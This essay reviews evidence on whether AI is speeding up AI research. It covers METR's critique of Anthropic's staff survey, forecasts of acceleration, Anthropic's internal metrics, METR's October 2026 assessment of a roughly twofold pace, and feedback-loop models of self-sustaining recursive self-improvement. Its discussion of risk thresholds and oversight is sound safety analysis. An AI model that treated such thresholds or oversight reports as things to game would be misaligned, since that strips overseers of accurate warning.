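In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have picked the same option as one who thought it was 45%, even though a 45% chance would still be cause for concern. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

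The framing may also have pushed answers downward. Participants read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Five people at first gave an answer other than the lowest, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Four then indicated that the model didn't meet the threshold, and one never answered the question directly. Anthropic nevertheless reported that none of the participants thought the model met it, which, as METR noted, counted a missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but had seen only summaries of the conversations.

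METR considered the small sample a lesser problem than poor calibration. Its 2025 trial had shown how badly people can judge AI's effect on their own work, and this question was harder because respondents had to judge what a model could do with tools nobody had built yet. METR also objected to the argument's logic. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without AI replacing every researcher.

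METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. METR had found no such ability in its own tests, and the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research.

Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. Anthropic suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered these numbers, but it didn't hold any. In the survey about the weaker Opus 4.6, five of 16 people had given similar answers before Anthropic followed up with them. The share was similar for both models, although such small samples could easily hide a difference. The weaknesses that staff described may be more informative than the counts. They included managing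 a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking results.

### Forecasts of acceleration

Forecasts address the pace of progress directly, but they depend even more on judgement. In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. It asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, for the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

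The study measured progress by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and halves the compute needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That period would have to begin by the start of 2027 to end before 2029.

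The median forecast was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought faster progress was most likely to come from post-training, and neither expected the supply of computing power to grow much faster. A tripling wouldn't necessarily be self-sustaining, since a single large jump in efficiency could also produce two very fast years.

The participants also said how their forecasts would change if AI passed certain tests. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, but the experts' only from 20% to 20.5%. The experts may have already expected AI to reach that level, or may have doubted that it would be enough. Beating people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. One participant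 wrote, citing Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers, that faster AI research would depend heavily on novelty and open-ended planning, and added that RE-Bench tests neither well. The experts in the study thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was tiny, and participants seem to have understood some of the questions differently. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and three others had done research in machine learning. The forecasts also predate most of the discoveries and benchmark results of 2026.

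People at AI companies tend to expect more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. This is three times the experts' figure for almost the same deadline, but the forecasts are for different events, either of which could happen without the other. Clark can see unpublished results, but he also works for a company that investors value partly for its prospects of rapid progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target and not a forecast.

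All of these numbers depend on a few uncertain judgements about how capable AI will become, how much of research it will take over, and how far the remaining human work and the supply of chips will hold it back. Forecasters often base these judgements on the same benchmarks and reports of uplift that they would need to check their forecasts, so agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would like to survey the same people again in later years, and could then compare the 2.5x they predicted for March 2027 with the uplift they report then.

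## Measured acceleration at AI companies

AI companies also keep records that depend less on memory, such as how much code their staff produce and how each new model does on the same internal test. In 2026 Anthropic published some of these records and let METR examine many more. They are the most direct evidence that progress has sped up at a leading company, but weaker evidence of how much of the speed-up AI caused.

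### What the companies count

Anthropic published its fullest set of figures in *When AI builds itself*, in June 2026.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 1x (2024) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) |
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3x (May 2025) | About 52x (April 2026) |
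| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Next research step better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

Merged code is code that has been added to the company's shared codebase, so the first measure leaves out discarded drafts. But it counts lines regardless of how useful they are, and Anthropic says that 8x almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

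The 52x speedup comes from a test in which Claude rewrites a training program to run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, so the original program has a lot of room for improvement. On the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already removed most of the waste, Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5%. The rise from 3x to 52x shows that models became much better at this kind of optimization within a year, but not that Anthropic trains its own models 52 times as efficiently.

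A Claude model judged the results in the last two rows. For the last row, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. The judge, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had done badly, the score doesn't show that the model has better judgement than they do. The rise from 51% is more informative, since all the models faced the same moments.

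Anthropic also gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

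OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 scored 57.9% on the company's self-improvement index, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.5. A higher score means that a model is a more capable research assistant, but the index doesn't measure whether OpenAI's research has sped up. OpenAI's figures on its own use of agents, such as the 100-fold growth in the research compute that coding agents use, measure research inputs rather than results.

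In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that every leading laboratory could publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the laboratory divides its compute. On the first measure, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research took up about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. Neither percentage measures speed, because AI could lead a quarter of the work and do it no faster than people would. But if Anthropic publishes the same figures regularly, they will show how quickly people are handing over the remaining work, which the growth models need as an input.

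### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa assumes that a researcher divides the day between coding and everything else, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model:

uplift = M^β

Here M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. This β is unrelated to the one in the growth equation. If M is 8 and β is one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

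The simple model holds the share of time spent coding fixed. When coding speeds up, that share will fall if coding is a poor substitute for other research work, because the researcher will soon run out of useful code to write, and it will rise to nearly the whole day if coding is a good substitute. Kwa finds that the ease of substitution, shown as σ in the table, makes surprisingly little difference.

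| σ | Coding speed-up needed for 8x code | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

The first and last rows give the same eightfold output and almost the same uplift, although AI makes coding extremely fast in the first, where extra code is worth little, and only modestly faster in the last, where extra code is worth a lot. The uplifts are close partly by coincidence, because the effect of σ nearly cancels out when M is close to 7.4 (e²).

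The result depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. Kwa set it at one half after asking colleagues what seemed reasonable. The uplift is 1.9x if β is 30% and 4.3x if it is 70%.

The assumption that lines of code are equally valuable is also doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's new code uses 1.83 times as many lines as its old code to do the same work, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the real increase in output is about 4.4x. A version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. Staff may also write code because it has become fun, or build tools they barely need.

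Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and only Claude has checked the mathematics. By Redwood Research's formula, an uplift of 2.5x would make AI progress about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace.

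### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

By autumn the estimates had risen. On 5 November 2026 METR published the first detailed outside study of acceleration at a leading AI company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use from 12 August to 29 October. They also held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

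METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR drew one trend line through the scores before October 2025 and another through the scores since then, and compared their slopes. The second line is 1.9 times as steep, so Anthropic made almost two years of earlier progress in one year. The estimate changes with the choice of data and method:

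| Analysis of the AECI | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across METR's other methods | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |

METR gives two possible interpretations of the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case a comparison that includes those companies could understate its progress.

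Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x, reported earlier in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9x. Someone who looked only at released models could still see a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. The result surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

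Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose that the cuts existed and to publish its main conclusions. It also says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

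The study is still stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, because METR chose what to conclude and has no stake in the answer. Anthropic does have a stake. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down.

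### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can speed up by hiring faster, by buying more chips or by using better AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1x to 1.9x, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase and would have raised the pace to about 1.7x on its own. A fourfold uplift would produce roughly that pace under Redwood Research's formula.

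METR thinks AI is the main reason the pace has stayed high, but that other factors played a larger part when it first picked up in late 2025. This is a guess, reached partly by ruling out other explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also had the headcount data, which would have shown a hiring surge. Anthropic removed the detailed case for METR's view from the public version.

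Training compute is only part of a company's computing power, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses the same weights as Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% for AI and 36% for extra experiment compute.

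The staff interviews give this argument some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one researcher told METR that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. The argument is weakest in assuming that extra chips always cost the same. Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and from paying customers, and both may become more expensive as it takes more. If the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, METR's 80% could still be right. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how its experiment compute has grown.

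The disagreement also affects estimates of how much AI must be helping each researcher. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes, like Redwood Research, that AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of training runs. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress then has to become 2.5 times as fast if algorithms normally supply two-thirds of the total, or three times as fast if they supply half. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, so the labour uplift has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, the required uplift is between 4x and 9x.

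Cotra puts the present figure higher, at perhaps 10x, because a faster pace also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12x from internal models.

Tadepalli's and Cotra's reasoning are both consistent with a doubled pace. With Tadepalli's weights, a 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms would take a labour uplift of about 5.3x if experiment compute had stayed on its old path, but only 2.5x if compute had also risen 2.5-fold above that path. Tadepalli's account therefore requires no more uplift than Kwa estimated from code alone, while Cotra's requires staff to be right about a gain that people have often overestimated.

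METR saw no obvious bottleneck, including in experiment compute, that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis behind this assessment too. Tadepalli explains the lack of a compute bottleneck by saying that Anthropic can assign more chips to research. That could keep progress fast for a while, but a company can't keep raising the share of its chips it uses for experiments forever. Once that share stops rising, progress would depend on how fast the company can buy new chips.

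### The factor-of-two threshold

Whether the pace has doubled matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at that point. As Cotra describes the threshold, overall progress must be, or must soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

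In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a claim Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in the private version, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

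METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

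Since then the positions have moved closer together. In the documents for its share sale, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. The available measurements don't settle the question, because the interval from 1.5x to 2.8x includes values on both sides of 2x. The second condition is just as uncertain. If Tadepalli is right that extra compute caused much of the acceleration, Anthropic could argue that AI alone has not doubled its pace. But Anthropic would have had much less reason to move those chips to research if AI hadn't given its researchers more ideas to test, so it isn't obvious whether to credit the compute or the AI.

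Readers of the public report would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was. That difference between the public and private wording matters more for judging risk than the difference between 1.97x and 2x, which is too small to matter much.

### Other reasons for faster progress

AI progress has sped up before without much help from AI. In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on its own capability index, on METR's time horizon (the length of the tasks that models can complete) and on a combined mathematics index. Two straight lines fit the data best on all three measures, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

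Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, when Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. AI can't have done much of the research behind that acceleration, so a steeper trend on a capability index is not in itself a sign of a feedback loop.

Reasoning models arrived about a year before October 2025, so they alone don't explain METR's result, but they may have inflated it. For example, if Anthropic's models had gained 10 points a year in the first half of METR's baseline period and 20 points a year in the second half, after the change to reasoning, the baseline would average 15. If the pace then stayed at 20, it would look like an acceleration of 1.33x, even though the pace had not changed since the middle of the baseline period. This could explain a modest acceleration but not a near doubling, unless the earlier change was much larger than in this example.

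Reinforcement learning may have given a further temporary boost. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, notes that time horizons had begun to grow about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It attributes this to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning and predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute. If a company triples its total compute while raising the share for reinforcement learning from 1% to 50%, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 150-fold. After that, the share can at most double. METR could check for this effect because it had Anthropic's compute figures for each kind of training, but the public can't repeat the check.

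Larger models are another possible explanation for the acceleration. Claude Mythos belongs to a larger family than the earlier Opus models, and a larger model can score much higher without any new ideas. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump at Mythos followed by a new trend, which was still 1.63 times as steep as the old one. If size had been the only cause, progress should have returned to its old pace after the jump. The redrawn chart therefore supports a smaller acceleration rather than none, though it relies on few models and on one person's choice of where to put the lines.

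Companies may also have become better at training for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. The three Epoch AI measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and companies can use reinforcement learning directly. Scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML, rose at a steady rate, which fits this explanation because companies have not focused on its kind of task in training. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to write working machine-learning code without tools. Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in that rate.

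METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for much the same reason. Faster programming alone could still speed up AI research considerably, because programming is a large part of the work. It would help less with choosing research directions, which Anthropic considers people's main remaining advantage.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the pace is also becoming harder to measure for the public models that METR tests. As models approach the top of older benchmarks, an index has to rely on fewer and newer tests.

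Some researchers look for acceleration outside benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share grows, even if neither company speeds up. Revenue would be stronger evidence of acceleration if Anthropic still grew 10-fold a year once it made up most of the total.

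None of these explanations straightforwardly accounts for METR's whole result, but several could each account for part of it. There is a strong case that Anthropic has sped up. It is plausible that AI caused most of the speed-up, but only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence for this.

### Why a doubled pace can still level off

Even if AI caused the entire doubling, that wouldn't show that progress now accelerates by itself. METR's chart has two straight lines, which means progress went from one steady pace to a faster one, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would make the line curve upwards.

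A single improvement in research tools can double the pace of progress only temporarily. Suppose that people and chips double research input every year, that algorithmic efficiency also doubles every year, and that β in the growth equation is 1. If AI then doubles research input once and never improves again, efficiency at first grows twice as fast as before. But the faster progress uses up easy ideas, so the pace falls to 1.33 times the original after one year and 1.14 times after two. Cotra likewise argues that uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace.

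A pace that stays doubled therefore suggests that AI's help is growing. It may still be growing too slowly for the loop to sustain itself. When feedback strength r is below 1, each gain from people and chips leads to a further gain r times as large, which leads to another r times as large as that. With r at 0.5, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2. In general:

settled pace = 1 / (1 − r)

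A feedback strength (r) of 0.5 would produce a lasting doubling of the pace of progress, but it is well below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x corresponds to values of r from 0.33 to 0.64, if feedback caused all of the acceleration and the pace has settled. At r = 0.9 the pace would settle at 10x, so progress could become extremely fast and still depend on a growing supply of people and chips.

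Nobody knows whether the pace has settled. A loop with r above 1 would also pass through 2x as it accelerated, and one year of data is too short to distinguish it from a steady pace. Mowshowitz and Cotra both point out that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to fully automated research or superintelligence within about a year. METR's measurements are compatible with that path, but they are no stronger evidence for it than for a pace that levels off.

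The uplift reported by staff rose from 4x in March 2026 to about 12x in the autumn. If the AECI rose at the 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's chart, it gained about 17 points over those seven months, which gives a rough estimate of 7% more uplift per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the loop needs about 15% per point to sustain itself, or about 7% if algorithms have been improving as fast as Anson Ho estimates. The comparison assumes that a point means the same on both indices and that an informal report is comparable with a survey, so it can't show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on.

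The next year of data will be more informative than the last. If Anthropic's chips and staff grow at their usual rates and the slope of the index keeps rising, there will be much stronger evidence that the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the slope stays at about twice its old value, AI will have made the company's progress much faster in a lasting way, but that progress will still depend on growth in chips and staff.
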